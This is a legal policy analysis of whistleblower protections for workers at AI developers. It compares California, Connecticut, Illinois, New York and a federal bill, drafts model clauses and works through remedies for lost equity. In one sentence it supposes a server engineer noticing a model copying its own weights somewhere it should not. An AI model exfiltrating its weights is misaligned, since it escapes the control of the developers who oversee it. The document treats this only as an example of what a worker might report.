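It is hard to tell how much employees have used any of these laws. None of the dismissals at OpenAI and xAI described earlier seems to have led to a claim under SB 53, and a successful report through an internal channel might never become public. From January 2027, SB 53 requires California's attorney general to publish anonymised yearly figures on covered employees' reports. These figures should give a first indication, but they won't include reports that stayed inside a company.

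### The five compared

The table includes each state's general whistleblower law where an AI employee would depend on it.

| Law | Who may report | What they may report | To whom | Who can sue over retaliation | Start date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 and section 1102.5 | Any employee; only covered employees for catastrophic risk | Any breach of law; catastrophic risk | Breach: any government agency, or someone inside with authority. Risk: attorney general, federal authority, or someone inside with authority | The employee | 1 January 2026 |
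| Connecticut, SB 5 and section 31-51m | Any employee; only covered employees for catastrophic risk | Suspected breach of law; catastrophic risk, except loss of control alone | Breach: a public body. Risk: unclear | The attorney general under SB 5; the employee under section 31-51m | 1 October 2026; internal channel by 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois, SB 315 and the Whistleblower Act | Any employee; SB 315's own section protects only covered employees | Any breach of law; any substantial and specific danger | Government agencies, supervisors, officers and board members | The employee, under the Whistleblower Act | 1 January 2027; audits from 2028. The Whistleblower Act already applies |
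| New York, section 740 (the RAISE Act has no whistleblower clause) | Current and former employees, and individual contractors | Any breach of law; any substantial and specific danger | A supervisor, then usually a public body | The worker | Already in force; RAISE Act from 1 January 2027 |
| Federal bill, S.1792 | Current and former employees, and contractors | Breach of federal law; failure to respond to a substantial danger; security lapses | Managers, regulators, law enforcement, Congress | The worker, after a complaint to the Labor Department | Not law |

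### A contractor who fears 30 deaths

Suppose a freelance tester works for a frontier developer. She finds that its new model could help someone release a toxic chemical in a crowded building, and she estimates that 30 people would die. The company has not broken any law. She tells her supervisor, who does nothing. She then tells the state attorney general, and the company ends her contract.

In New York she would have a good claim. Section 740 covers individual contractors, 30 deaths are a substantial danger, and she told her supervisor before she went to a public body. The company could still argue that the danger wasn't specific enough, or that it ended the contract for another reason.

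The Illinois Whistleblower Act would cover her report to the attorney general regardless of the number of deaths, but only if she persuaded a court that she was really an employee. That would depend partly on how much control the company had over her work.

She would need to win more arguments in California. Sections 1102.5 and 1107.1 protect employees, and LawAI reads them as excluding contractors. But California generally presumes that a worker is an employee unless the company shows, among other things, that her work falls outside its usual business. An AI developer might struggle to show that about someone who tests its models.

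Even as a covered employee, she would face the threshold of more than 50 deaths and serious injuries combined, so 30 deaths and 21 serious injuries would be enough. The law also refers to a risk of harm on that scale, so if she expects 30 deaths but sees a real chance of 60, she could argue that the risk is "foreseeable and material". But the statute doesn't specify how likely the worse outcome has to be, and she would be making this argument after losing her work.

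In Connecticut she would face the same threshold. She would also have to show that she was the developer's employee, that the law protects reports to the attorney general, and that it forbids a dismissal even if no written policy authorised it. She couldn't bring the case herself under SB 5.

The federal bill would cover her as a contractor, and her supervisor's inaction would help to show a failure to respond.

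Her position would change if she worked for an outside testing firm instead of contracting with the developer directly. New York's section 740 and Illinois's Whistleblower Act deal mainly with a worker who reports her own employer's practices, but here the danger would come from her employer's client. Without punishing her personally, the developer could stop hiring the firm, which might then let her go for lack of work.

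## Which reports, people and channels should a model law protect?

The freelance tester who feared 30 deaths would have a good claim in New York and a doubtful one in California, because the two states' laws differ on which dangers count and who may report them. A state that writes its own law has to decide both questions. It could also go further than either state, for example by protecting employees who go to the press in an emergency.

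### Illegal acts, a number of deaths, or any substantial danger

A legislature could protect only reports of illegal conduct. Companies would then know in advance what their staff may report, and officials could usually act on the reports. LawAI points out that California's attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene in a danger that involves no illegal conduct, so a tester who reports one could risk her job to inform someone who may be unable to act. But this option helps only where legislators have foreseen a danger and banned the conduct that creates it, and AI models gain new abilities much faster than legislatures pass laws.

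California and Connecticut also protect some reports of dangers that break no law, but only if the danger threatens more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. A high threshold keeps out minor complaints and reassures companies that an argument about a product won't turn into a lawsuit. LawAI calls the 50-person threshold unprecedented and fears that it will silence people who can't estimate the harm from a new kind of risk. Luskin (2025), in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, adds that companies will contest each phrase of the definition of these dangers in court.

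The list of causes attached to the threshold creates another gap. LawAI imagines a model that gives excellent advice on building conventional explosives for terrorist attacks. California's list doesn't include conventional explosives, so this risk falls outside it no matter how many people could die. A state that wants a threshold could at least drop the list. Ganz and Koch consider it best practice to leave the causes open, so that workers can report any kind of risk.

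The broadest test is a "substantial and specific danger", which Illinois, New York and the federal Whistleblower Protection Act all use. The federal act covers government employees, and courts have interpreted its wording for decades. Sayidali and colleagues note that judges have not required a catastrophe. In one case, Teresa Chambers, chief of the US Park Police, lost her job after telling the *Washington Post* that a shortage of officers was making parks and roads less safe. In *Chambers v. Department of the Interior* (2008), a federal appeals court held that judges should consider how likely the harm is, how soon it might happen and how serious it would be. Chambers got her job back in 2011.

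Those factors suit a tester who can offer only a probability. Suppose a company is about to release a model legally, and three employees each give a different warning.

| Warning | Average deaths | Illegal acts only | More than 50 deaths or injuries | Substantial and specific danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A 2% chance that the model helps someone kill 500 people with a toxin | 10 | Not protected | Protected if a court considers 2% a "material" risk | Probably protected |
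| A 90% chance that it helps someone kill 40 people | 36 | Not protected | Not protected | Protected |
| The race between AI companies will end in disaster one day | Unknown | Not protected | Probably not protected | Probably not protected, because the danger is distant and general |

The numerical threshold gives the better protection to the warning with fewer expected deaths. The broader test avoids that result, and the word "specific" still excludes general complaints about the industry. Its weakness is that a judge might dismiss a 2% risk as speculative. A legislature could prevent this with one extra sentence:

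> A worker may report a breach of any federal, state or local law. A worker may also report a substantial and specific danger to public health, public safety or national security from an AI system, whether or not it involves a breach of law. An unlikely danger may be substantial if the possible harm is severe.

The clause mentions breaches of law even though most states already protect those reports. Ganz and Koch explain that an AI law may cover people whom the state's general whistleblower law does not, such as outside testers, and those people need the AI law to protect their reports of illegal acts too.

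### Should the company have had a chance to respond?

The federal bill protects reports of a "failure to appropriately respond" to a danger, not reports of the danger itself. This condition makes some sense, because every advanced model poses some danger and a company that finds and repairs a fault has done nothing wrong. LawAI thought the bill met almost all of its criteria for a good law, and liked that employees wouldn't have to point to a legal violation.

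Gitau and colleagues want Congress to delete the condition. They argue that no other federal whistleblower law has one like it, that the bill doesn't define an appropriate response, and that a company could use even a cosmetic response as a defence. They also fear that an employee would have to establish both the danger and the inadequate response.

The bill partly addresses that last objection by protecting a report about conduct that the worker "reasonably believes" is a violation. She needs only a reasonable belief that the response was inadequate, not proof. But she might still find that hard to judge. If her manager adds a filter that blocks a third of the dangerous answers and promises to review the rest next month, she can't know whether a court will call that appropriate.

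A state that wants companies to hear about dangers first can require employees to tell their company before going elsewhere, as New York does, with exceptions for emergencies and for cases where an internal report would be pointless. An employee can then tell whether she has complied, because she knows whether she told her manager. Under the federal bill, her protection depends instead on how well her manager reacted.

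### Honest belief or reasonable belief?

Illinois protects an employee who believes in good faith, meaning honestly, that there is a danger. California, New York and the federal bill require a reasonable belief, so other people must be able to see why she held it. Luskin regards California's standard as a departure from normal whistleblower law, while LawAI considers it friendly to whistleblowers. LawAI's view is more accurate, since the Sarbanes-Oxley Act and the law for federal employees both require a reasonable belief.

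A whistleblower with little evidence can meet a good-faith test more easily than a reasonable-belief test. But a good-faith test gives the company's lawyers a reason to question her motives, and at least a third of the whistleblowers Beri and Baker studied had a grudge. A reasonable-belief test focuses on her evidence instead. It also protects the company from someone who is sincere but badly mistaken.

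Ganz and Koch would ask whether a reasonable person with similar expertise in the same circumstances "would believe the same". A court wouldn't expect a recruiter who overhears a conversation to analyse test results, but might expect a biologist on the safety team to have checked the obvious alternatives. But "would" could cause trouble because AI experts often disagree. If ten equally qualified testers saw the same results and only three thought the model was dangerous, a company could argue that a reasonable tester wouldn't have believed it. Changing "would believe" to "could believe" would protect those three testers.

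A belief is reasonable if a person with the worker's training and access to information could hold it, even if others with the same training would disagree. The worker's motive does not matter, and neither does whether someone else had already reported the problem.

The second sentence follows another of Ganz and Koch's recommendations. They say employers often use mixed motives and earlier disclosures to defeat good claims.

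There is a case for keeping the good-faith standard for internal reports, since a mistaken message to the board harms a company much less than a mistaken call to a regulator. But the ban on retaliation then has to use the same standard, and California's ban does not.

### Which employees, and who else?

LawAI acknowledges that limiting protection to safety staff has an advantage, because these employees are best placed to assess a risk and their reports should be better informed. But they aren't always the first to notice a problem. An engineer who maintains the servers might see a model copying its weights somewhere it shouldn't. The reasonable-belief test already filters out uninformed reports, and it depends on the evidence rather than on the employee's job title, which the company controls.

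A model law should also cover contractors. AI companies often use them for red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave, so leaving them out would exclude people hired specifically to find dangers. It would also give a company that wants to discourage whistleblowing a reason to use contractors instead of employees.

Former employees need protection because a company can still hurt them after they leave, with a bad reference, a lawsuit or exclusion from a share sale. Applicants need it because companies could otherwise refuse to hire known whistleblowers. Gitau and colleagues would also protect anyone who lawfully helps another person report, such as a colleague who explains the test logs. Ganz and Koch would add a whistleblower's close relatives and people the company wrongly suspects of reporting. The European Union's Whistleblower Directive of 2019 already covers helpers,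 colleagues and relatives.

Board members are harder to cover. They see internal reports that nobody else outside management sees, and they may be the only people who know that executives ignored one. But shareholders normally choose the board, and a court that reinstated a director they had voted out would override their decision. A state could protect directors from lawsuits and threats for reporting concerns while leaving shareholders free to replace them.

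### Testers who work for somebody else

Outside evaluation organisations test models before release, often under unpaid partnerships with the developer. Gitau and colleagues note that these testers could discover that a company had published only its favourable results or had designed a test to make a model look less capable. But the testers work for the evaluation organisation, and under the federal bill an "employer" has to pay the worker, so they would have no protection against a developer that doesn't pay them.

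The Labor Department dismissed over 1,000 of the first 1,600 Sarbanes-Oxley complaints, many because the worker's employer was a private subsidiary of a listed company. Congress extended the act to subsidiaries in 2010. In 2014, the Supreme Court held in *Lawson v. FMR LLC* that the act also protects employees of a listed company's private contractors. Another federal law protects the staff of government contractors and grant recipients.

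The best argument against including evaluators is that developers mostly give them access voluntarily. A company that risks a lawsuit whenever it ends a partnership may start fewer of them, and the public would then learn less about its models. This matters less in Illinois, which will require outside audits from 2028. Elsewhere, a legislature could protect evaluators for the length of an existing agreement without forcing a developer to renew it:

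> "Worker" means a developer's current or former employee, contractor, adviser, volunteer or director, an applicant for any of these positions, and any person or organisation that has a written agreement with the developer to examine an unreleased AI system. A developer may not cut short or reduce agreed access because of a protected report.

Including organisations allows the evaluation group itself to sue, as Gitau and colleagues propose. The group loses the access, while its employees might have no personal loss to claim for. Requiring a written agreement excludes people who broke into a system, but it also excludes informal testers, so evaluators would have to get their terms in writing.

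### Warnings that are part of the job

A company that fires a safety tester after she files a worrying report could argue that she was just doing her job, not blowing the whistle. Some courts have accepted this argument. In *Willis v. Department of Agriculture* (1998), a federal appeals court denied protection to an official who had reported that farms were breaking conservation rules, because checking farms was part of his ordinary duties. Congress changed the law in 2012, although federal employees whose main job is to investigate and disclose wrongdoing must still meet an extra requirement to show reprisal.

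At an AI company, the gap would exclude the people who find the most dangers. A law that protects only safety staff makes this worse, since a company can describe nearly everything they report as routine work. A fair concern on the other side is that a tester may file dozens of reports a year, so almost any dismissal will follow one of them. But she would still have to show that a report contributed to the dismissal, and most routine reports don't upset anyone.

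California's section 1102.5 already covers duty speech, and other states can do the same in a few words:

> A report qualifies for protection whether or not making it is part of the worker's duties.

Ganz and Koch want this without any heightened scrutiny, such as the extra requirement federal investigators face. The clause wouldn't settle every dispute about what a job includes, and it wouldn't make Korbak's conversations with METR protected reports.

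### Managers, the board and government offices

New York requires most workers to tell their employer before going to a public body, since managers can usually fix a problem fastest. Telling the employer first can expose an AI tester, so letting her choose between internal and external reports, as California does, is safer. Most employees may report internally first anyway, as half of the whistleblowers Beri and Baker studied did.

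An anonymous route to the board helps when the problem is a manager. Who runs it matters a lot. LawAI observes that a company's own lawyers owe their duty to the company. Ganz and Koch would put the board in charge and keep executives and the legal team out of it. A state could also add a ban on unmasking anonymous employees, which California's law lacks:

> The board shall oversee the anonymous channel. The developer's executives and lawyers may not control it, and nobody may try to identify a person who uses it.

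Anonymous reporting can't stop a manager from correctly guessing who made the report. An investigator may also need to ask the person who made it more questions, which a system that lets them exchange messages anonymously makes possible.

The attorney general can take a company to court but may not understand the test results, while an expert office might understand them but lack the power to act. California's Office of Emergency Services has no clear power to make a company change its behaviour, according to LawAI. New York is setting up an office in its financial regulator to receive incident reports. Members of the public will be able to submit them as well as developers, according to IRMI, a publisher on insurance and risk. But that system is for incidents that have already happened, so a tester who predicts one would need another route. A state could let workers report to either the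 attorney general or an expert office, and require the two to share what they receive.

Legislators can hold hearings and change the law, but they can also leak a report or use it for a campaign. The federal bill covers reports to any member of Congress. At a minimum, a state law should make clear whether it protects reports to legislators. California's law leaves this unclear for members of Congress, and Luskin adds that its reference to "the Attorney General" could mean California's or the federal government's.

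Independent safety researchers may understand a report better than any official, and an employee could ask them whether her fears make sense before risking her career. But nobody has chosen them on the public's behalf, they may have no secure systems, and some hope to work for a competitor of her employer. Ganz and Koch describe a service called Third Opinion that avoids some of these problems by letting an employee consult an expert without revealing confidential information. A legislature could go further by having the expert office approve a list of researchers who promise secrecy, and counting a report to any of them as a report to the office. The office might take the names from California's new certification system for AI evaluators.

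### May an employee go to the press?

Two papers that the AI Whistleblower Initiative published in July 2026 disagree about whether a law should protect public disclosures, although Ganz and Koch worked on both. The general guide advises against such protection because it would be "unprecedented in the US". Gitau and colleagues' analysis of the federal bill also calls it unprecedented but recommends it under certain conditions.

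The United States has protected public disclosures for decades. The Whistleblower Protection Act covers "any disclosure" by a federal employee who reasonably believes that it shows a breach of law or a substantial and specific danger. The only exceptions are disclosures that a statute specifically forbids and information that an executive order keeps secret for defence or foreign policy reasons. Chambers had spoken to a newspaper. Robert MacLean, an air marshal, told a reporter in 2003 that the government was removing marshals from overnight flights. His agency's regulations forbade this, but the Supreme Court ruled for him 7–2 in 2015 because a regulation did not count as a "law" prohibiting the disclosure.

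The claim is closer to the truth for private companies. In *Tides v. Boeing* (2011), a federal appeals court held that the Sarbanes-Oxley Act did not protect two auditors who had gone to a Seattle newspaper, because the Act does not list the press as a recipient. But in 1982 a federal court in Kansas held that the Occupational Safety and Health Act protected a construction company's worker who had spoken to a newspaper about safety. No American statute seems to set out when a private employee may go public.

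The EU directive protects a whistleblower who goes public after reporting to an authority, if nobody took appropriate action in time. She may also go public immediately if she has reasonable grounds to believe the public interest is in imminent or manifest danger, such as a risk of irreversible damage. She may do the same if an authority is unlikely to deal with the problem or would expose her to retaliation, for instance because it is colluding with the company. The directive mainly concerns breaches of EU law, so it isn't a model for the danger standard.

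Gitau and colleagues' conditions are considerably looser than the EU's. They would let an employee go public after reporting only to her manager, if nothing adequate happened within a reasonable time. She could also go public if she reasonably believed that an internal or external report would bring retaliation. Many AI employees could reasonably believe that about their managers, so this exception might cover nearly everyone. Under these conditions, the two OpenAI employees who warned executives about poor monitoring could have gone to a newspaper, whereas the EU's rules would normally have required them to try an authority first.

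Gitau and colleagues argue that public disclosure could take the place of heavier regulation, because a company could innovate freely while its staff remained able to alert the public. That may be too optimistic, since the public often can't do much about a danger except complain. The strongest argument against it is that nobody can take back a published secret, and a detailed warning about a weapon could help someone build it. They would exclude only classified information, which most dangerous test results at a private company are not. A narrower clause could limit what the employee publishes:

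> A worker may warn the public if she has told a government office and it has not acted within the legal deadline, or if she reasonably believes that serious harm is imminent. She may describe the danger and the developer's response, but may not publish model weights, source code or instructions that would help someone cause the harm.

### Cancelling silencing terms or forbidding them

Under the milder approach to confidentiality contracts, a legislature declares that no contract can take away a worker's right to report. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act does this, and LawAI recommends its wording to states. This approach needs no regulator and doesn't penalise a company for using a standard form. But it helps a worker only if she already knows that a contract term that forbids reporting is void.

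A state may also be unable to copy all of that wording. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act cancels agreements that send future disputes to private arbitration, but the Federal Arbitration Act overrides most state rules of that kind. In 2023, a federal appeals court blocked California's attempt to stop employers from requiring such agreements. Congress could make an exception for AI whistleblowers, as the federal bill would.

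The SEC forbids the contract terms themselves. Rule 21F-17 bars anyone from impeding a person from reporting a possible securities violation to the commission, including by threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. In its first case under the rule, in 2015, the SEC fined the engineering company KBR $130,000 over a form for witnesses in internal investigations. Under the form, witnesses could be disciplined if they discussed the matter without the legal department's approval. The SEC didn't need to show that the form had silenced anyone, and it knew of no employee who had been silenced.

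Companies can fairly complain about paying for a sentence that harmed nobody. But adding an exception to a form costs very little, and Gitau and colleagues are right that cancelling a term after someone has spoken does nothing for those who never do. A state can use both approaches:

> A developer may not impose, keep or threaten to enforce any term that a worker could reasonably read as restricting a protected report. Any such term is void. Every confidentiality agreement must explain in plain language that the worker may make protected reports without telling the developer.

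This clause would apply to every worker, while California's ban helps only covered employees. It still wouldn't prohibit every agreement that restricts criticism. OpenAI's old exit agreement, for example, banned criticism in general, and most criticism isn't a protected report. A legislature that wants to end such agreements has to ban them separately.

### Keeping trade secrets safe

When a danger breaks no law, LawAI would let workers report it only to a designated government office that can handle secrets, to address companies' fear of leaks. But the employee then has nowhere else to go if the office is slow or under political pressure. A compromise is to allow confidential reports to several offices and reserve the detailed evidence for the most secure one.

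Government systems aren't perfectly safe either. In 2015 the federal personnel office disclosed that hackers had taken records on more than 21 million people. An office that collected test results on weapons from every AI company would be an attractive target. It could reduce the risk by first asking for a short description of the problem and where the evidence is, then sending inspectors to examine it at the company. The state should also exempt reports from public records requests and punish officials who leak them. California's law requires neither anonymity nor confidentiality for reports to its attorney general, according to LawAI.

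Federal trade secret law gives immunity only for reports of suspected violations, and a state can't extend that immunity. If a tester reports a danger that breaks no law, state law might stop her company from firing her, but the company could still sue her under federal law. A state could probably close this gap by requiring developers to take reasonable steps against substantial dangers. A tester who reported her suspicion that the company had ignored such a danger would then be reporting a suspected violation. But companies would probably fight this new safety duty much harder than a whistleblower clause.

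### What the receiving office needs

New York has done the most to prepare for reports. StateScoop's *New York attorney general creates unit to oversee AI safety and enforcement* (2026) says the new AI unit will provide technical expertise to investigators throughout the attorney general's office. Its leader, Cristy Phillips, was previously a special counsel in the office's Economic Justice Division. EconoTimes reported in November that the unit was hiring, but it isn't yet clear how many AI specialists it will have.

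Other states may struggle to hire technical staff for a whistleblower office. StateScoop reports that 75% of state technology officials surveyed in November named insufficient staffing as a major challenge, and 56% had no dedicated AI budget. The survey mostly concerned governments' own use of AI, but a whistleblower office would compete for the same people, and also with companies that pay an engineer $560,000 a year.

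The office might not have to be large. Suppose the AI companies in a state have 20,000 workers and one in 200 makes a report each year. If each of those 100 reports takes two specialists two weeks, the office would need about nine specialists. New York charges large developers for the cost of state oversight, and a similar charge would let a state fund the office without using general taxes. The specialists also need the power to demand documents and question staff, because a company can refuse a voluntary request.

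Finally, the office has to reply. The EU directive requires authorities to acknowledge a report within seven days and give feedback within three months, or six in justified cases. Ganz and Koch support deadlines because they say people keep quiet mainly because they believe nobody will act. In Beri and Baker's cases, about as many whistleblowers had feared retaliation as had doubted that anyone would act, which doesn't fully support that claim. But such doubt is still common, and a deadline is an easy way to address it.

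Three months is too long for a warning about a model that the company plans to release in two weeks. California already treats urgent cases separately for companies, which must report an incident within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. A whistleblower office could sort its reports in the same way:

> The office shall acknowledge every report within seven days and tell the worker what it has done within three months. If a report describes a danger that may cause serious harm within 30 days, a technical specialist shall review it within two working days.

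Short deadlines can encourage an office to send empty replies, so officials should have to state whether they have examined the evidence and asked the company about it. They may have to withhold the details during an investigation. An anonymous worker can read the reply through the secure portal she used to send her report.

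## What remedies would cover an AI employee's losses?

When an AI company fires an engineer for making a protected report, she first has to prove that the report was the reason. She then has to persuade a court to count her shares among her losses, and these make up three-quarters of her pay once the share price has tripled. A state can write clauses that help with both, but it cannot prevent some of her losses.

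### Proving why the company fired her

Under California's contributing-factor test, an employee has to show that her report more likely than not played some part in her dismissal. The company must then show by "clear and convincing" evidence that it would have fired her anyway, which means showing that this is highly probable. If the jury thinks the company's explanation is only slightly more likely than not, the company loses.

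California courts used to disagree about whether to apply this test. Seyfarth's *Cal-Peculiarities 2025 Edition* (2025), a law firm's guide for employers, explains that the state's Supreme Court settled the question in *Lawson v. PPG Architectural Finishes* (2022). The court rejected an approach from a 1973 federal discrimination case, under which the employer only has to offer a legitimate reason and the worker must then show that it is a pretext. That is hard to show when the company holds most of the evidence.

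An employer that meets the higher standard wins outright. Littler's *Courts Clarify California Whistleblower Law* describes a case in which the employer proved that it would have taken the same action anyway, so the jury awarded the whistleblower nothing. The Court of Appeal then ruled that he was not the winning party and could not recover legal fees, though a worker in the same position under California's discrimination law still can.

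Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 497* (2023), which took effect in 2024, a court presumes retaliation if an employer punishes a worker within 90 days of certain protected acts, unless the employer rebuts the presumption. Equal Rights Advocates, a gender-justice organisation, explains that the state's Labor Commissioner had been unable to pursue many claims because workers struggled to prove their employer's motive.

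The presumption is weaker than Ganz and Koch suggest when they urge other legislatures to copy it and describe it as treating such punishment as unlawful "by default". Crowell's *Amendments to California's Retaliation Law Lighten the Burden for Employees* places it at the first step of the older test, where the employer can still give a legitimate reason and shift the burden back to the worker. An employee who can already use the contributing-factor test may gain little from the presumption, since a dismissal soon after a report is some evidence of a link even without it.

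The presumption may not cover every report by an AI employee either. It is in section 98.6 of the Labor Code, which protects conduct described in Chapter 5, including reports of illegal acts under section 1102.5. SB 53's whistleblower rules are in a separate Chapter 5.1, which opens with the definitions in the California Legislature's *California § 1107* (2025). A company could argue that the presumption doesn't apply when a covered employee reports a catastrophic risk but no illegal act.

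The 90 days also start too early, when the employee makes the report. Suppose an engineer tells the attorney general about a danger in January, and the company first learns of the report when an investigator contacts it in May. The presumption has already expired. A model law should start the 90 days when the company learns of the report.

### When the company blames a breach of confidentiality

Suppose the engineer emails some test results to her personal account and then sends them to the attorney general. A month later, an investigator calls the company. That week the company searches her email, finds the message and fires her for breaching confidentiality.

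She would begin with the timing and the search. If the company searched only her account, and only after the investigator's call, her report probably prompted the search. The company could reply that it fires anyone who sends secret files home. To prove this by clear and convincing evidence, it would need something like a written rule and records of firing other people for the same thing. If six colleagues had sent themselves similar files and kept their jobs, the company would have trouble explaining why it fired her.

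It might try to avoid that comparison by arguing that her email fell under section 1102.5's exemption for breaches of trade secrets. SB 53's whistleblower section, as FindLaw reproduces it, has no such exemption, so a covered employee who reports a catastrophic risk may be in a stronger position than a colleague who reports an ordinary breach of law.

The California Court of Appeal's *Shah v. Skillz Inc* (2024) shows how quickly a company can build this kind of case. Gautam Shah was a finance director at Skillz, a mobile-gaming company that had not yet gone public. In January 2018 he asked for a promotion and more pay, and raised a dispute over his stock options. Days later an executive ordered a search of his emails, which showed that he had forwarded a confidential consultant's report to his personal account. That same day, without speaking to him, a committee recommended dismissing him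 for cause, and the company fired him and cancelled all his options, including those that had vested.

Shah said he had wanted to read the report on his iPad at home. The executive who ordered the search testified that downloading a confidential file was not by itself grounds for dismissal. A jury found that the company had used "cause" as a pretext to keep Shah from exercising his vested options. Shah was not a whistleblower, but a company could treat one the same way.

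A state could deal with both the clock and the copied files:

> If a developer acts against a worker within 90 days of learning of her protected report, a court shall presume that the report contributed to the action. The developer must then prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same without the report. It may not rely on her copying or disclosing information if she took no more than she reasonably needed for the report and kept it secure.

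Companies are reasonably concerned about employees taking files, since a personal email account is easier to break into than a well-run company's servers. Under this clause, an engineer who emailed herself detailed instructions for making a toxin might still lose her case. She would do better to tell the government office where to find the evidence at the company.

### Two years of lost pay

Suppose the case takes two years and the engineer earns nothing in the meantime. She loses $560,000 in salary and, at the tripled share price, $1.68 million in shares that would have vested, or $2.24 million in total. If she never gets her job back, she also loses the last year of her grant, worth another $840,000, which brings the total to $3.08 million.

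| What the court awards | Amount | Share of the two-year loss | Share of the loss including the last year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salary | $560,000 | 25% | 18% |
| Double salary | $1.12 million | 50% | 36% |
| Salary and shares | $2.24 million | 100% | 73% |
| Double salary, plus shares | $2.8 million | 125% | 91% |
| Double salary and double shares | $4.48 million | 200% | 145% |

At the original share price, double salary would have covered her two-year loss. As the share price rises, a salary-based award covers less of her loss.

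Courts normally subtract what a worker earned elsewhere, which can reduce the award further. If she found the $420,000-a-year job from the earlier example after six months, she would earn $630,000 by the end of the two years. A court that counted only her old salary but subtracted everything she earned at the new job would award her nothing, even though she had lost $1.61 million. A law should therefore count shares in both the old and new pay, or in neither.

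The federal bill provides double back pay with interest, reinstatement and compensatory damages. Gitau and colleagues think the bill probably allows a court to count lost shares, but they want Congress to say so explicitly because so few cases have dealt with the question.

California's position is less clear. SB 53's whistleblower section covers legal fees and court orders but doesn't mention back pay or damages. The lawyers writing for Bloomberg Government criticise it for not explicitly authorising compensation. LawAI thinks the Labor Code's existing remedies apply, and SB 53 preserves remedies under other state laws. Section 98.6 of the code offers reinstatement, lost wages and lost "work benefits", but it may not cover reports of catastrophic risk, for the same reason that the 90-day presumption may not. A new law should set out an employee's remedies in one section.

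### Do lost shares count as lost pay?

The California Supreme Court considered a dispute over forfeited company shares in *Schachter v. Citigroup, Inc.* (2009). David Schachter, a stockbroker, had chosen to take 5% of his pay in restricted stock at a discount. He would forfeit the shares if he resigned within two years of receiving them. He resigned within that time and sued for the pay he had given up for the shares.

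The court agreed that the stock was a wage, but held that he had not earned the unvested shares because he chose to leave before they vested. It distinguished workers whom a company dismisses without good cause. They may be entitled to at least a proportionate part of a promised bonus, because one party to a contract may not stop the other from completing it.

That passage helps an engineer whose company fired her for reporting, since she was willing to stay until her shares vested. But the case concerned a man who had quit, so the court's remarks about dismissal do not bind later courts. Even if a judge followed them, a proportionate part could be much less than the full grant. If the company fired her one month before a yearly instalment vested, she might get eleven-twelfths of that instalment and nothing from later years.

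In *Shah*, the Court of Appeal held that stock options are not wages under the Labor Code. It reasoned that a wage is an "amount", whereas an option is a contractual right to buy shares at a set price, and nobody can know what it will be worth. Shah could still recover his vested options as damages for breach of contract, but not punitive damages or his legal fees.

Gitau and colleagues rightly cite this ruling as a source of uncertainty for AI whistleblowers, but it doesn't settle their cases. Shah's retaliation claim depended on his options being wages, because he said the company had punished him for asserting his right to them. An engineer punished for reporting a crime has a retaliation claim whether or not her shares count as wages. *Shah* didn't decide whether a court would include those shares in her losses, and it concerned only options that had already vested.

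The restricted stock units that many AI employees receive fall between the two cases. Once the company is listed, they have a public market price, as Schachter's shares did. But Schachter could vote his shares and collect dividends from the start, while a stock unit is only a promise to deliver a share later. OpenAI's profit participation units are even less like anything these courts considered.

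### When to value them

The size of an award can depend heavily on the date the court uses to value the shares. Skillz's expert put Shah's loss at $41,032, using an appraisal made for tax purposes before his dismissal. Skillz went public in December 2020, and its shares opened at $17.89. When the same expert used the average price in the months after employees were free to sell, the loss was about $6.7 million. The jury had awarded $11.6 million.

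The California Court of Appeal set Shah's damages at $6,694,000. Contract damages usually depend on the value on the day of the breach, because the injured person could buy replacement shares that day. Shah couldn't, because the shares had no open market. The court added that the company's approach would let a startup take back options "with relative impunity" before it went public. Courts in Delaware, where many American companies are incorporated, go further and sometimes use the highest price during a reasonable period after the breach.

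The Delaware approach treats the worker as if she had timed her sale perfectly, which no real investor does. A simpler rule is to value the shares on the first day a current employee could have sold them. For Anthropic, that would usually be the day the shares vested or came out of the lock-up, and for OpenAI, the day of the next tender offer. Under this rule, the worker gets nothing extra if the price doubles afterwards, but she is protected if it collapses before the judgment.

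An employee who has left also needs to be able to sell. Skillz arranged some private share sales before it listed, and an executive testified that it had asked "people inside the company" whether they wanted to take part. He did not explain how a former employee could have joined. An equity clause could cover all of this:

> A developer that retaliates against a worker must give her every share, option, profit unit or similar award that she would have received by staying, on the original dates, until it reinstates her or a court compensates her for future losses. If it misses a date, it must pay her what the award was worth on the first day a current employee could have sold it, plus interest. It must let her sell in any tender offer on the same terms as current employees. It may not cancel, buy back or restrict vested awards because of a protected report or because she refused to sign an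 agreement that limits criticism.

The last few words cover exit contracts like the one Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign. A company could still cancel the shares of someone who had actually sold its secrets, if her contract allowed it.

### What employers would object to

Gitau and colleagues want back pay, including shares, to be doubled. The engineer would then receive $4.48 million, which is $1.4 million more than she would lose even if she never got her job back. Employers would call some of these awards windfalls, but Gitau and colleagues argue that large awards deter retaliation and that $600,000 is too little to matter to a company that spends $6 billion a year on stock compensation. Doubling also partly compensates for how rarely workers win.

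But an award that depends on the share price is an odd deterrent, because two companies could retaliate in the same way and the one whose shares had risen would pay several times more. An award that doubled the engineer's salary but counted her shares only once would give her $2.8 million, or 91% of her full loss, and would leave deterrence to penalties.

Compensation for the last year of vesting is harder to justify than for the first two, because she might have quit or lost her job for another reason. A court could reduce the award based on the chance that she would have stayed. If that chance were 80%, she would get $672,000 for that year instead of $840,000. Gitau and colleagues mention a more generous alternative, in which all her remaining shares vest at once. Employers would have good reason to object to this, since the paper compares its effect to that of a reward.

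A second worry is that poor performers will file reports to protect their jobs. At the tripled share price, each three months of employment is worth $280,000 to the engineer, so an employee who expects to lose her job has a strong reason to find something to report. Managers might then postpone justified dismissals until the 90 days are over.

Some employees would certainly file a report just to make themselves harder to fire. But a report needs a reasonable basis to qualify, and poor reviews from before the report give a company good evidence to rebut the presumption. The risk is greatest at companies that don't write down their concerns about an employee until they have decided to fire that person. Safety testers are a separate problem, because those who file a report every month are always within the 90 days. A legislature could exclude their routine test results by limiting the presumption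 to reports of a breach of law or a substantial danger.

### Keeping her paid during the case

A court order in the first weeks could prevent most of the loss. Under SB 53, a covered employee can ask for temporary relief as soon as she sues, and the court must grant appropriate relief if there is reasonable cause to believe the company retaliated. The court must also consider whether her dismissal would deter her colleagues from asserting their rights. The order stays in effect during an appeal, but the company may still discipline her for something unrelated. If a judge put the engineer back on the payroll after two months, she would lose about $187,000 instead of $2.24 million.

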